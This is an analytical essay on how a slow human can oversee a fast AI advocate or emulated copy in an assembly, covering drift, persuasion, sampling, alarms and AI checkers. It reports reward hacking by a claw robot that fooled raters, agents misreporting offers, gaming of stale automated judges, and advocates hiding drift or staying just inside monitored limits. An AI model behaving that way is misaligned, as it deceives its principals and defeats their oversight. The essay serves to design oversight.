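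How far an advocate drifts in the rest of the night depends on the kind of drift. Some drift is random, as when an advocate phrases Ana's view a little too strongly one day and a little too weakly the next. These errors partly cancel, so the typical distance from the starting point grows with the square root of the number of steps. In the same calendar time, an advocate at k = 1,000 takes 1,000 times as many steps as one at k = 1, so it drifts about 32 times as far.

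A steady pull adds up faster, because all its steps go in the same direction. If the pull closes 1% of the remaining gap each day, about 3.5% of the gap is left after 333 days. An advocate pulled from 80 towards 50 would be at about 51 when Ana woke up.

The table compares one eight-hour night at each speed. The daily rates are assumptions, chosen to be too small for anyone to notice in a single day.

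| Kind of drift | Distance from 80 at k = 1 | Distance from 80 at k = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Random, typically one point a day | 0.6 points | 18 points |
| Steady pull towards 50, closing 1% of the gap a day | 0.1 points | 29 points |
| Random, but an anchor removes a tenth of any error each day | 0.6 points | 2.3 points |

The last row shows why an anchor helps a fast advocate more than a slow one. With the anchor, random errors level off at about 2.3 points, however long the night lasts. An anchor also limits a steady pull. In the earlier example, the anchored advocate settled at 70 at both k = 10 and k = 1,000, only sooner at the higher speed.

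If the advocate has no anchor, the software can restart it from Ana's mandate at intervals without waking her. Random drift of one point a day typically reaches five points after 25 of the advocate's days, which is 36 minutes of Ana's time, so the software would have to restart it that often. After each restart, the advocate loses what it has learned from the debate unless it keeps notes, and notes written by a drifting advocate can carry the drift across the restart.

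These calculations extrapolate far beyond short experiments. Djurdjevac Conrad and colleagues ran some discussions for 40 rounds and found similar overall patterns, but a night at k = 1,000 could hold 333 daily rounds. Models may settle early, as Taubenfeld's agents did, moving most in the first round. They may also drift in new ways that 40 rounds are too few to reveal.

### When the principal is the one who moves

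The gap also widens if Ana changes her mind and her advocate doesn't. She might read an article about the outer planets, talk to her sister and move to 70. If nobody has told her advocate, it isn't at fault for still arguing for 80, but it no longer represents her view.

A principal's views change at human speed, so this cause contributes little drift during a single night and more over a long deliberation. If the assembly sits for two weeks of Ana's time, 38 years pass for her advocate. Her views may change only slightly in those two weeks, but an advocate that treats its first interview with her as permanent would defend her old views for decades of its own time. She can prevent this by sending it a correction whenever her view changes. The advocate should treat the correction as the new anchor, replacing 80 with 70 in every later round.

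Changes in Ana's own position can also hide drift. If the advocate drifts to 60 overnight and persuades Ana to move to 60 in its morning report, the gap between them is zero. Anyone who measured only that gap would conclude that the advocate had been faithful.

### When the advocate has heard a better argument

Persuasion is the hardest cause to judge. Suppose that 200 days into the night's debate, a member responds to Ana's reason for waiting, which is that people should first decide what the planets are for. The member points out that during a century's wait, the assembly will live through 100,000 years of its own time. Slow people will probably have much less influence by then, so Ana should settle the question soon if she wants people like her to have a say. The advocate finds no good reply and concludes that Ana should be at 40.

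If the argument is sound, an advocate that ignores it serves Ana badly. But she has never heard the argument, and from the outside, the move from 80 to 40 looks the same as yielding to a majority.

One possible standard is that the change is legitimate if Ana would accept it after hearing the argument at her own pace. This excludes many bad changes, because an advocate that merely followed the majority or drifted towards its model's prior has either no argument to show her or one that she can see through.

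One objection is that a skilled advocate could persuade its principal to agree to almost anything. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), AI systems and people argued for positions on British policy in text conversations that typically lasted 14 minutes. Among participants who had opposed the position, 48% of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting it. Human persuaders, who included champion debaters, won over between 24% and 34%.

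An AI can also persuade people on both sides of a question. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, had a chatbot argue against each participant's existing view of universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone. One openly persuasive conversation raised the share of people taking the chatbot's side by 21 percentage points, and both supporters and opponents of the payment shifted.

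This is a serious problem for the test. If Ana would accept 40 after hearing a good case for it, and someone else at 40 would accept 80 after hearing a good case for that, acceptance is stronger evidence about the speaker's skill than about the planets.

Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved the same measure by only about one point. The effect was small largely because the subject seldom came up, and 40% of the participants assigned to hidden persuasion never had a conversation that mentioned basic income. This should not reassure Ana much, because her morning briefing would be an open conversation about the subject on which her advocate wants her approval.

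But "almost anything" is too strong. About half of the opponents in the study by Hackenburg and colleagues did not end up supporting the AI's position. Velez and colleagues deliberately chose a subject on which many Americans have no settled opinion, so someone who has thought about the planets for years may be harder to persuade.

Hearing the argument at her own pace would also partly protect Ana. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to replies of about 51 words, sent after about 92 seconds, it was no longer more persuasive than coached champion debaters. It still shifted people's opinions by an average of about 10 points on a 100-point scale, down from about 14 without those limits.

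We can roughly estimate how strongly Ana's acceptance of an argument indicates that it is sound. We assume that half of the arguments that move her advocate are sound, and that she would accept 90% of those. Nobody knows what share of the unsound ones she would accept, so we use the 48% figure as a stand-in.

| Ana's response | Chance that the argument is sound |
|---|---|
| She accepts it | 65% |
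| She rejects it | 16% |

Ana's rejection of the argument is much stronger evidence than her acceptance, so the advocate should go back to 80 if she rejects it. If she accepts it, she has a reason to look further before she lets her vote change.

She could hear the other side from an equally capable advocate, with the same word count and time. If this cut the share of unsound arguments she accepted from 48% to 20%, and she still accepted 90% of the sound ones, an argument she accepted would have an 82% chance of being sound. Neither persuasion study tested a two-sided briefing, so the 20% is only a guess.

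Waiting may help too. In a separate part of their study, Velez and colleagues had a chatbot present social media favourably, and about 60% of its effect on people's attitudes remained after three weeks. Ana could give her answer after the briefing and again a few days later, and change her instructions only if both answers agreed. At k = 1,000, three days of reflection for Ana would be more than eight years for the assembly.

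In the meantime, the advocate should keep her position at 80, as the mixed advocate would, and tell the assembly that it is taking the argument to her. A human lawyer who comes to doubt a client's case can advise the client to settle, but must keep presenting the case until the client agrees.

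## When the advocate is an emulated copy of its principal

Ana might try to avoid drift by sending a copy of herself, made by emulating her brain. The copy would start with her memories and values, so it would need no interview, and no company's model prior would bias it away from her views. Nobody has yet emulated a human brain.

### How far away emulation is

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes emulation from simulation. A simulation gives the same outputs as a brain, while an emulation does so by reproducing the brain's internal processes. The report's example of a simulation is a language model trained on someone's diary. Asked about a childhood memory that isn't in the diary, the model will probably invent one. An emulation would remember the event or report that it couldn't.

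Researchers mapped about one cubic millimetre of human brain in enough detail to see the connections between cells, but had fully checked only 104 of its neurons. A whole human brain has about 86 billion neurons. In March 2026, the company Eon Systems ran a model of a fruit fly's 139,255 neurons inside a simulated body, which walked and groomed itself. But the simulated fly can't form memories, according to Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026), and an advocate with that limitation couldn't follow a debate.

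Some projects with similar names don't aim to copy a particular person. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) describes a plan to train an AI model on brain imaging from roughly 100 people. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* puts human emulation a few decades away. Experts in *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) didn't expect it soon either, though they thought AI could speed it up.

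Current methods also map a brain by slicing it up after death, which would leave no principal to represent. Ana could send a copy while she was alive only if someone invented a scan she would survive. If she were already an emulation running at human speed, copying her would be easy, but she could also move to faster hardware and attend the debate herself.

### What speed would cost

In *The Age of Em* (2016), the economist Robin Hanson forecasts a society of emulations that run at many different speeds. Brain cells signal far more slowly than electronic circuits, so he expects that, over a wide range of speeds, thinking twice as fast will cost about twice as much. In the blog post *Fast Em Bosses*, he puts the top of that range at perhaps a million times human speed.

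Memory costs set a floor. As Grace explains in *Time flies when robots rule the earth* (2015), an emulation that runs twice as fast needs twice the computing power but about the same memory. The cost of running it for one calendar hour is therefore roughly:

cost = c × k + m

Here c is the cost of an hour's computing at human speed, k is the speed ratio and m is the cost of storing the emulation's state for an hour. Slowing down saves money until m becomes the larger part of the cost. Hanson's middle estimate for this point was about one ten-billionth of human speed.

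At any speed Ana is likely to consider, memory costs almost nothing, so a year of experience costs the same however quickly the copy lives it. Sending a copy to the assembly for a week at k = 1,000 would cost about as much as running it for 19 years at human speed.

*Variations*, a chapter of Hanson's book, estimates that the most common emulation speed is within a factor of four of 1,000 times human speed, or between 250 and 4,000 times. One reason not to run much faster is that signals take time to travel. Hanson calculates that emulations running at 1,000 times human speed must be within 15 kilometres of one another to meet comfortably in virtual reality. If Ana's copy ran on a computer 6,000 kilometres away, light would take 0.04 seconds to make the round trip, which the others would experience as a 40-second wait for every reply. The copy would therefore have to run on a computer near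 the assembly, even if that was far from Ana.

These forecasts concern a technology that doesn't exist, and they assume cheap emulations in competitive markets. Hanson also expects a faster mind to gain more in more important negotiations, because it can out-think the other parties. Rich members might therefore pay for copies that run at 4,000 times human speed while Ana's runs at 1,000.

### What 19 years would do to a copy

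A copy could pass every test at bedtime and still go wrong later. Zanichelli and colleagues note that a model can qualify as an emulation without being accurate. Ana's copy would have to learn and forget as she would, for years, and a small error in how it formed memories might not show on the first day. In the McGovern Institute's *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?*, researcher Jeffrey Brown warns that people could hurt themselves by handing their agency to a digital model that isn't really them.

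A perfect copy would still change, because people do. In one calendar week at k = 1,000, it would live through about 19 years. If Ana is 40, her copy would have the experience of a 59-year-old by the end of that week.

Some of the copy's views might stay the same through every speech in the assembly, then change because of something it experiences. *Americans Can Imagine Changing Partisan Affiliation* (Coppock, Green and Porter, 2025) confirms that typical campaign messages don't change which party Americans identify with, although those loyalties change over time. When the researchers asked people to imagine extraordinary events, such as one party causing an economic collapse, 12% of partisans thought they would switch. People also tend to underestimate how much their own values will change, which psychologists call the end of history illusion. Ana may therefore expect too little change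 in her copy.

Later, the copy might change too little. Hanson expects minds to become inflexible after a few centuries of experience. At k = 1,000, a copy would gain three centuries of experience in less than four months of its principal's time.

Its relationships would suffer much sooner. A ten-minute call with Ana's sister would take up a week of the copy's time. If it slowed down to human speed for a two-hour family dinner, it would miss 83 days of debate. It would probably spend most of its life with other members of the assembly. By the weekend, the copy could have gone 15 years without a proper conversation with Ana's sister, although she would have spoken to it five or six days earlier.

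These new relationships could affect its loyalties. Hanson expects faster emulations to have higher status and to form their own class, which would feel grateful to humans but not respect them. Even a copy that kept its affection for Ana would have a personal stake in the vote, because it would experience the century's wait at the assembly's speed. If the copy moved from 80 to 30, it might have found a good argument, or it might not want to wait that long.

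An AI advocate starts out less like Ana than her emulation does, but it has no sister to lose touch with, and its operator can restart it from her mandate. An emulation could technically be restarted from a backup too, and Hanson thinks emulations could afford to save one every five minutes of their own time, or every 0.3 seconds of Ana's. But restoring a backup from 19 years earlier would discard 19 years of someone's life.

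### What a copy's advice is worth

In *On the Limits of Idealized Values*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith examines the view that ideal reflection, the most ambitious standard for a trustee, determines what is valuable for a person. He imagines a ghost version of himself that leaves his body, travels anywhere in space and time, and sees how other choices would have turned out. The ghost has unlimited patience but isn't much cleverer than Carlsmith, who trusts it partly for that reason.

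Carlsmith then gives the ghost more freedom. It can copy itself and try out changes to its own mind while other copies supervise. It can build a civilisation, and eventually it reports back on what it values.

Copies that start out almost the same might return with different advice, depending on what they learned first. The original also can't easily tell whether a copy has gained insight or been corrupted. Carlsmith imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods but regularly turns altruists into egoists. An altruist might call this brainwashing before reading the novel, but would call it a discovery afterwards. The copy's approval of how its views changed doesn't settle the question, because a brainwashed copy would approve too.

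If emulation worked, Ana could run a small version of this experiment. Suppose three copies study the same arguments in different orders and return with answers of 85, 70 and 20. Two of the three favour waiting, but their average is 58, which none of them believes. Ana has to choose how to combine their answers, and the copies may disagree about that too. If all three returned with 20, she would know that the order made little difference, but not that 20 was right, because all three started with her blind spots.

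There is a good case for listening to emulated copies. Ana would probably trust her own opinion more after a week of reading, and a copy could read for a year. One reader of Carlsmith's essay suggests deferring in small steps, with each version approving a slightly better-placed one. That works for obvious faults such as fatigue, but the reader accepts that it soon leads back to hard questions about which kind of reflection is best. Another reader argues that people with firm convictions have more to lose by deferring, since they may give up something worth fighting for in favor of a somewhat arbitrary process.

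Carlsmith concludes that counterfactual selves can advise a person, but that the person still chooses whom to follow: "Your counterfactual self does not bind you." Ana's copy would be real rather than counterfactual, which might give it authority over its own life but not over hers. She should treat its verdict like advice from an old friend who knows the subject well and stands to gain from the result.

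Hanson describes a way to use a copy's judgment when its reasons would take too long to explain. Two copies enter a sealed "safe", and only one bit of information, such as a yes or no, comes out. Ana's advocate could send in a copy of itself to put its case to a fresh copy of Ana, who would report whether she agreed. At k = 1,000, they could talk for 200 days in under five hours of Ana's time. As with Ana's morning briefing, a yes would be weak evidence that the case was sound, especially since this advocate would know exactly how to persuade her. Someone would also have to decide what happened to the two people in the safe afterwards.

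### What Ana would owe her copy

A closer copy of Ana can represent her better, but it is also harder to justify treating as a tool. If the copy has her feelings as well as her opinions, it presumably has an interest in staying alive, keeping its friends and having some say over its future. Nobody knows whether an emulation would be conscious. Caitlin Lienkaemper, another researcher at the McGovern Institute, notes that no theory of consciousness is complete enough to make a measurement trustworthy.

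Hanson predicts that emulations will think of ending a short-lived copy as choosing not to remember a part of themselves, rather than as death. The economist Bryan Caplan objected at Econlib (2016) that Hanson tacitly assumes emulations are just as human as we are. Even if that assumption is right, Hanson's prediction describes only how emulations might feel, and doesn't show that ending them is harmless. A copy that ends after a week in the assembly loses 19 years of memories, far more than the hour lost by a copy that ends after an hour.

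Ana could agree before the scan that her copy will end when the debate does, and the copy would remember agreeing. That might count as consent for the first few hours, but it counts for much less after 19 years, when the copy's reasons for living may include people Ana has never met.

Ana therefore needs ways to recall the copy other than switching it off. She could withdraw its authority and let it go on living. She could pause it, which destroys nothing, but each day of the pause would put it 2.7 years behind its friends. She could also retire it at human speed, where 30 years would cost about the same as 11 days in the assembly. Slower retirement would cost less per calendar year, but only because the copy would experience less. Grace writes that "immortality looks a lot like dying" at Hanson's slowest speeds.

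Before making the copy, Ana should set aside money for its retirement. This is fairer to the copy, and it also protects her, because a copy that expects recall to kill it has a strong reason to hide how far its views have moved.

### Shorter lives, fresh copies and shared memories

Ana could limit the separation by using each copy briefly. Hanson calls copies that do one short task and then end or retire "spurs". He expects them to cut costs by a factor of two or three, but expects what they would have learned from the task to be lost. Ana could also periodically replace her advocate with a fresh copy of herself.

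The table shows one calendar week at k = 1,000. The last row uses the 25-day restart interval suggested earlier for limiting random drift.

| Copies used in a week | Time each lives apart from Ana | Cost of retiring them all for 30 years, compared with the cost of the debate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19 years | 1.6 times |
| 7, one a day | 2.7 years | 11 times |
| 280, one every 36 minutes | 25 days | 440 times |

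Frequent replacement keeps the advocate close to Ana but creates far more people to look after. If she can't pay for their retirement, she has to end or pause them. Each replacement must also learn what has happened in the debate, probably from notes by the copy it replaces. If Ana's views change during the week, copies from Monday's scan will still hold her old views, and only a new scan will pass the change on.

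Merging a copy's memories back into Ana would avoid some of this. She would understand the debate as a participant, and the copy's experiences would survive in some form. But nobody knows how to do it. Hanson assumes in his forecast that people will understand brains too poorly to make more than limited changes to them, and he treats mind merging as a departure from his main scenario.

Even if merging worked, the burden would fall on Ana. Merging after one week would add 19 years of memories to her own 40, and merging after two weeks would add 38. If the copy had drifted, she might wake up agreeing with it, and nobody with her original view would be left to object.

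### Who would hold the vote

A copy that is a person might also ask for a vote of its own. Participants in an early online discussion of democracy among emulations saw that giving each mind one vote would let people gain power by copying themselves. Their proposals would be awkward for someone who made a copy only to speak for her.

One participant suggested splitting a person's vote equally between them and their copies. Ana and her advocate would then have half a vote each. She would lose nothing if both voted to wait, but if the copy had changed its mind, their half-votes would cancel out and Ana would have no influence on the result.

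Another suggestion was to give copies a vote only after they had grown different enough from the original. A participant compared this to making children wait 18 years to vote. At k = 1,000, Ana's copy would live through 18 years in six and a half days. By then it might well be different enough to deserve its own vote, but that difference would also make it an unreliable judge of how to cast Ana's.

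Hanson thinks that weighting votes by speed is feasible, though it would require intrusive monitoring. Under that rule, the copy's own vote would count 1,000 times as much as Ana's. One participant in the online discussion asked about such a rule, and another replied that if people can buy speed, the rule roughly means more power for the rich.

The assembly could instead let Ana keep her vote, allow the copy to cast it only while she authorises this, and decide separately whether the copy should also have its own vote. If it does, the copy can use that vote to oppose a century's wait openly. Ana would then have to decide whether she still trusted it to argue for 80 on her behalf.

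## How a slow principal can check a fast advocate

Whether Ana sends an AI system or a copy of herself, she has to decide each day if she still trusts it. That depends on what it has said in her name, and she can read only a tiny part of that.

### The reading gap

Suppose the advocate writes 100 words a second, less than a fifth of the peak rate that OpenAI offered in August 2026. It would produce 8.64 million words a day. Brysbaert estimated that people read non-fiction at 238 words a minute. At that speed, Ana can read about 7,100 words in half an hour, or 0.08% of that day's output. Reading all of it would take her 605 hours, or 25 days without sleep.

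With k measured in words, reading for h hours a day lets Ana cover this share of the output:

share = h / (24 × k)

A hundred words a second corresponds to a k of about 25. At k = 1,000, a principal who reads for half an hour a day covers 0.002% of the advocate's daily output, and one who reads for eight hours covers only 0.03%.

Tallinn and Ngo, in *Automating Supervision of AI Delegates*, expect human checking to fail eventually where AI systems decide faster and generate more data than people can follow. They mention the Flash Crash of 2010, when fast trading algorithms sent prices crashing within minutes. But they also think users' judgments of even a small fraction of what an AI does could reveal more about whether it is trying to do what users want than any other data now available. Ana may therefore learn more in her half hour than she would expect from reading 0.08% of the words,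 depending on which words she reads.

### What a random sample can find

Suppose each of the advocate's contributions is 100 words long, and a share p of them misstate Ana's views. If she reads n contributions at random, the chance that she sees no misstatement is (1 − p)ⁿ. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one, she needs to bring that down to 5%, which takes roughly 3/p contributions:

| Share of contributions that misstate her views | Contributions she must read | Reading time |
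|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 12 minutes |
| 2% | 149 | 1 hour |
| 1% | 299 | 2 hours |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 21 hours |

The sample size Ana needs doesn't depend on the length of the debate. A sample of 149 works as well for ten million contributions as for 10,000, so a faster advocate doesn't give her any more to read.

A fast advocate makes more mistakes because it says more. At 100 words a second, it makes 86,400 contributions of 100 words each in a day, and a 2% error rate means 1,728 misstatements. If its principal, Ana, reads 149 randomly chosen contributions and finds nothing wrong, she can be 95% confident that the error rate is below 2%, but there could still be more than a thousand misstatements.

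The main weakness of sampling is that it is likely to miss rare, serious errors. If the advocate reveals the shortest wait Ana would accept, even once, that could harm her more than a thousand clumsy paraphrases. She can read 71 contributions in half an hour, so her chance of seeing the one with that error is less than 0.1%.

The calculation assumes that Ana recognises a misstatement when she reads it. If she notices only half of them, she has to read 299 contributions instead of 149 to detect a 2% error rate. She may also need context, because a remark like "60 years would be better than nothing" could be a concession or an answer to a hypothetical question.

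Software should draw the sample after the debate, so that the advocate can't predict which contributions Ana will read. It should also spread the sample over the whole debate, because an advocate that drifts will sound more like her at the beginning than at the end. If she compares ten early contributions with ten late ones, she may notice a change that she would miss by reading only one group.

Slow people can pool their reading only if they share an advocate. With a common mandate, 43 people reading for half an hour each could get through the 2,995 contributions needed to detect a 0.1% error rate. If each of the 43 has a separate advocate, they have 43 records to check, and pooling doesn't reduce how much each person must read.

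### Police patrols and fire alarms

Legislatures have a similar problem with government agencies, which do far more than any committee can inspect. McCubbins and Schwartz (1984), in *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, distinguished two ways the US Congress can supervise agencies. In "police patrol" oversight, Congress itself examines a sample of an agency's activities to find violations and discourage them. In "fire alarm" oversight, it sets rules that let citizens and interest groups examine an agency's decisions, complain about them and seek a remedy.

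The *Congressional Oversight Manual* (2026) from the Congressional Research Service (CRS) gives an example of a patrol and of an alarm. Subcommittees of both houses patrol every year by questioning agency leaders about their budgets. The alarm came in 2014, when CNN and an inspector general reported long waits at some veterans' health facilities and said that veterans had died while waiting for care. Congress then investigated and passed legislation.

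*Introduction to the American Political Process* (Magazinnik) outlines the argument that legislators prefer alarms because other people do the monitoring and Congress can concentrate on what its voters care about. McCubbins and Schwartz concluded that agencies are highly accountable. In *Learning from Oversight*, Lupia and McCubbins (1994) describe a more pessimistic camp, which expects expert officials to mislead legislators systematically, so that delegating a decision amounts to giving it up.

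Ana's random sample is a form of "police patrol" oversight, which she can carry out only while she is awake. Alarms raised by others suit her better in one respect, because the other members and their advocates hear everything her advocate says and can react at the assembly's speed.

Magazinnik also presents an objection by the political scientist Rachel Potter, who thinks McCubbins and Schwartz overlooked how agencies respond to the procedures they work under. One of Potter's cases is the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 American health insurance law. Its more than 2,400 pages did not settle whether insured women would have to pay for contraception, and the Department of Health and Human Services decided the question by making a rule. Someone checking only whether the department had broken the law's explicit terms would have found no violation.

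An advocate could likewise learn to stay just inside the limits Ana monitors, or make concessions on subjects her mandate doesn't mention. She should therefore vary what she checks and have the software alert her whenever the advocate makes a commitment on a new subject.

### Four alarms for an advocate

Ana could set up alarms of four kinds:

| Alarm | What sets it off | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
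| Rival advocates | A rival notices that Ana's advocate is contradicting her published position | Errors that help the rival |
| People with similar views | An ally sees the advocate concede something they both wanted to protect | Errors about views that only Ana holds |
| Size of commitment | The advocate is about to concede more than a set amount | Anything it gives away in conversation |
| Distance from the last approved position | The advocate's answers to private questions put Ana more than five points from 80 | A lost reason behind an unchanged number |

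Tallinn and Ngo expect AI systems to monitor one another to some extent without anyone arranging it. For example, if one trading system takes extreme positions that move the market, the others have a reason to find out why and could report it for investigation. Members of an assembly have more mixed incentives. If Ana's advocate moves from 80 to 60, the members at 10 have no reason to complain, though they would object if it moved to 95. Rivals are therefore better at catching exaggeration, and allies at catching concessions. Both might stay silent about a bargain that suits everyone except Ana.

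Rivals also need to know what the principal authorised. She can publish her fixed positions but not the shortest wait she would accept, so only trusted allies or her own software can check that the advocate keeps to that limit.

A hostile member could raise false alarms to exhaust Ana or hold up a vote. The assembly could give each member a few alarms and take one away whenever a complaint proves baseless. It could also send complaints first to another slow person who is awake in a different time zone. If that person takes five minutes to decide whether to wake Ana, the assembly waits three and a half days at k = 1,000, far less than if nobody looked at the complaint until morning.

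Tomašev and colleagues propose a similar alarm for commitments. Agents that haven't earned much trust would have a cap on the value of their transactions, and a failure in an important, irreversible task would stop the work or bring in a human. For an advocate, the cap should apply to the total of its commitments since Ana's last approval. Otherwise the advocate could cut the wait from 100 years to 60 in 40 one-year steps without exceeding the cap.

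The distance alarm similarly needs to compare each day with Ana's approved 80 rather than with the day before. Suppose the advocate is subject to the steady pull described earlier, which moves it from 80 toward 50 by closing 1% of the remaining gap each day. It never moves more than 0.3 points in a day, so an alarm based on daily changes would not go off all night. An alarm based on the distance from 80 would go off on day 19, after 27 minutes of Ana's time.

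The software can measure the advocate's position by asking a copy of it, in private, where Ana stands and why. The copy's answers will vary even if nothing has changed. If they have a standard deviation of two points, an alarm set at five points would go off by mistake about four times in 333 daily measurements. Averaging four independent answers each day would remove nearly all of these false alarms. When an alarm is real, Ana still has to work out which of the four causes of drift is responsible.

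### Summaries

Ana will be tempted to read a summary instead of the record. If she has half an hour to read it, each word of the summary has to cover about 1,200 words of debate, and whoever writes it decides what to leave out.

If the advocate writes the account of its own work, Ana is asking it to report on itself. Tallinn and Ngo describe an AI that controlled a robotic claw and earned rewards when a person judged that it had grasped a ball. It learned to put the claw between the ball and the camera so that it only appeared to hold the ball. An advocate that learns from Ana's approval could likewise learn to write reports that make it look successful even when it has failed. Pan and colleagues have already found agents misreporting offers to the users they were negotiating for.

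She can test a summary for false claims by picking five sentences and asking to see the passages behind them. That won't reveal omissions, so she also has to take a few contributions from her random sample and check whether the summary mentions what they were about.

She could have someone else write the summary. Tomašev and colleagues consider chains of agents in which a supervisor monitors a worker and sends a signed report to the person who set the task. That person then monitors only how well the supervisor can monitor the worker. They suggest that a trusted third party could certify the supervisor's methods. A signature proves who wrote a report and that nobody has altered it, but a careless supervisor can still sign a bad report.

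The assembly can publish a complete list of votes and commitments, with one line for each, so Ana doesn't need a summary of them. A list leaves less room for a flattering account.

### A second AI as the checker

A second AI can read all 8.64 million words. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute (AISI), 2026) describes it as typical for one advanced AI agent to review another agent's actions and its written reasoning about them.

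A checker helps Ana find many more misstatements for the same amount of reading. Suppose one contribution in 1,000 misstates her views, and the checker catches 90% of these but also flags 1% of the accurate ones. In a day's 86,400 contributions, it would flag 78 of the 86 misstatements and 863 accurate contributions. If Ana read 71 of the flagged contributions each day, she would find about six misstatements a day. If she read 71 contributions chosen at random from the whole day's output instead, she would find about one misstatement every two weeks.

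These rates are illustrative, and they don't show which misstatements the checker misses. If the checker runs on the same model as the advocate, it may miss exactly the ones that matter. Suppose the model's prior is 40, and the advocate tells the assembly that Ana would welcome a careful early settlement. The checker may find this a sensible reading of her views for the same reason the advocate did.

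*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found this pattern when models graded one another's answers. A judge marked a wrong answer as right if it had made the same mistake itself. Every judge overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own provider or family. Judges also underrated more accurate models, so a weak checker could raise false alarms about a strong advocate.

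Ana could use a checker from a different company, but the evidence suggests that this helps less than one would hope:

- *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that the errors of judges from different providers were about as correlated as those of judges from the same provider.
- *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with another, cheaper kind of AI judge. The language models repeated nearly all of one such judge's confident errors, even when their instructions warned them about its known weaknesses.
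- *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) tested pairs drawn from 15 open-weight models in five families. Mixing families lowered the correlation between their errors "but not the blind spot".

The last result can happen because the share of misstatements that two checkers both miss depends on how accurate each one is as well as on how much their misses overlap. Suppose two checkers each miss 10% of misstatements and the correlation between their misses is 0.5. About 5.5% of misstatements will get past both. If Ana replaces one of them with a checker from another family that misses 20%, and the correlation falls to 0.3, about 5.6% will still get past both.

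In that study, the models judged fixed claims rather than each other's writing, and errors may overlap more when one model judges another's work. The study also tested probes, which read a model's internal activity. The probes' errors were at least as correlated as those in the models' answers, and harder to detect.

With three or more checkers, comparing them in pairs can't show how often they all miss the same misstatement. Suppose each of three checkers misses ten misstatements out of 100, and each pair shares five of those misses. All three might miss the same five, or there might be none that all three miss. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) cites a proof that this limit applies to evaluators in general.

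Mixed panels can still help. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* also cites a 2024 study in which a jury of smaller models from different families did better than one large judge on several tests. But Ana should treat agreement among the judges as weaker evidence than it appears. In up to 28% of the comparisons in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, a statistical test that treated every judge's vote as independent found a significant difference between two systems, while a test that allowed for shared errors did not.

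She can measure how well the checker catches some kinds of error by planting them. Before the checker reads the record, her software adds false statements of her views to the checker's copy. If the checker catches all of 29 planted errors, she can be 95% confident that it catches at least 90% of errors of that kind. Many of the planted errors should make her views look closer to the model's own, since the checker is most likely to miss those. She should also write new ones regularly. Tallinn and Ngo describe experiments in which an automated judge stood in for human feedback. When people stopped supplying new judgments, the AI eventually found bad behaviour that the judge still scored highly.

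The checker should also work from Ana's original answers rather than the advocate's notes about her, so that an error in the notes doesn't mislead both the checker and the advocate. Ana shouldn't rely on the checker to work out what the advocate is thinking, because a model's written reasoning is becoming a weaker guide to its behaviour. Pachocki and colleagues (2026) warn of this in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, as does AISI.

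### Why so few people corrected their agents

Habermolt, the public platform for AI representatives, tried to make checking easy. According to Low and colleagues, a language model scored each unreviewed action by its risk of misrepresenting the user. The platform sent each user a weekly email with the riskiest action at the top and a link to a page where they could edit or withdraw the agent's opinion, or ask for a rewrite.

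Hardly anyone did. Of the 91 users who had submitted an opinion through one of the platform's own agents, only 8 ever revised one.

The other 83 may have been satisfied, so the figure doesn't show that their agents misrepresented them. They may also not have cared. Low and Duys think people won't check their agents if a deliberation won't change anything. Low and Duys had planned the revision feature as an afterthought but came to see it as the most important part, because an agent that nobody corrects ends up reflecting the company that built its model. Ana has more reason to check, since the assembly's vote will bind her. But she has to keep checking throughout the debate, and she may lose interest after a few weeks without a problem.

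The scoring method also had a weakness, because the model compared each action with the agent's stored memory of the user, not with the user. If the agent had misunderstood the user in the interview and then acted on that misunderstanding, the action would have looked safe.

Low and colleagues studied 15 complaints that users made to their agents. About half followed a one-off email listing actions that the team had picked as risky, so the count doesn't measure how often users complain unprompted. In their complaints, some users toned down claims that were too strong, for example by changing a description of AI from "essential" to "supporting" infrastructure. Others added a position that the agent had left out, or asked for simpler language. These agents were often on the right side but misjudged how strongly or how simply their users would put things. A checker that looked only for reversed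 positions would have missed these errors.

The rewrites could also go wrong. One user brought up the failure of central planning in the Soviet Union. The agent accepted the point but kept its original conclusion in favour of world government, and the user gave up. Users saved nine revisions, two of which contained substantial passages they had written themselves. Ana should therefore read the corrected version before she approves it.

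Habermolt also could not tell whether a user who made a correction meant "my agent got this wrong" or "I have changed my mind". If the agent was wrong, it may have made the same mistake in other debates, but if the user has changed their mind, the agent's earlier statements were accurate when it made them. Low and colleagues suggest asking the user which one applies.

Corrections also didn't change the agent's past contributions to similar debates. They usually updated the agent's profile, which affected what it said next, but the user had to find and fix older statements one by one. Low and colleagues point out that this problem gets worse as an agent becomes more active. If 1% of a day's contributions by Ana's advocate repeat the same mistake, she would have 864 to find.

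### A routine that fits in 30 minutes

Ana could divide her half hour like this:

| Time | What she does | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | Reads the alarms, most serious first, with the passages that set them off | About 1,200 words |
| 8 minutes | Reads the list of votes and commitments | About 75 lines |
| 10 minutes | Reads contributions that the software drew at random | 23 contributions |
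| 4 minutes | Reads the contributions that a second AI ranks as riskiest | 9 contributions |
| 3 minutes | Labels each problem as an error or a change of mind, and confirms or changes her position | One or two clicks for each |

One of the 23 random contributions should be a planted error, to test whether Ana is still paying attention. The other 22 a day add up to 154 in a week, just over the 149 she needs to catch a 2% error rate. If she labels a statement an error, the software should search the record for similar statements and have the advocate correct them publicly. If she labels it a change of mind, the software should update her approved position, so that the distance alarm measures from the new position.

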